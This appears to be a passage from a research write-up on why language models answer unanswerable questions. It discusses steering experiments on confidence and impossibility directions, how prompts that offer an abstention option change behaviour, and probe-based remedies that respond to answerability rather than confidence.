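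This mechanism may or may not explain why models answer unanswerable questions. A question about a whaling treaty or a cotangent uses familiar terms, which might suppress a default refusal in the same way as a famous name. Comparing matched unanswerable questions about well-known and obscure subjects could test this. The steering results for impossible problems suggest a different mechanism, because adding the impossibility direction made models call results undefined but almost never made them say "I cannot" or "I do not know".

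### Why confidence can still drive abstention

Steering Gemma's confidence had a strong effect on its abstentions, but that experiment made abstaining easier than it is in ordinary use, where models answer despite internal signs of unanswerability. The prompt listed abstention as a numbered option and encouraged caution, so the model could abstain by choosing "5". A user's question normally comes with no such option, so an objection has to compete with ordinary answers for probability, and the model has to produce the wording itself. The prompt can make a large difference. Ahn and colleagues found that Qwen identified four times as many flaws when the prompt merely mentioned that the question might have issues.

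Giving models an explicit option to abstain is not enough. The reasoning models had been told to say "I don't know" and still failed on roughly half of the problems or more. Part of the reason may be that confidence and answerability are different signals. Wagner's models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones that they got wrong. A model that decides by comparing its confidence with a threshold will therefore answer many unanswerable questions, even if its hidden states clearly mark them as unanswerable. This would also explain why remedies that respond to answerability itself can improve behaviour that a confidence threshold leaves unchanged. Examples are the probe that inserts an instruction during reasoning and Wagner's use of a probe to choose which premises to check.
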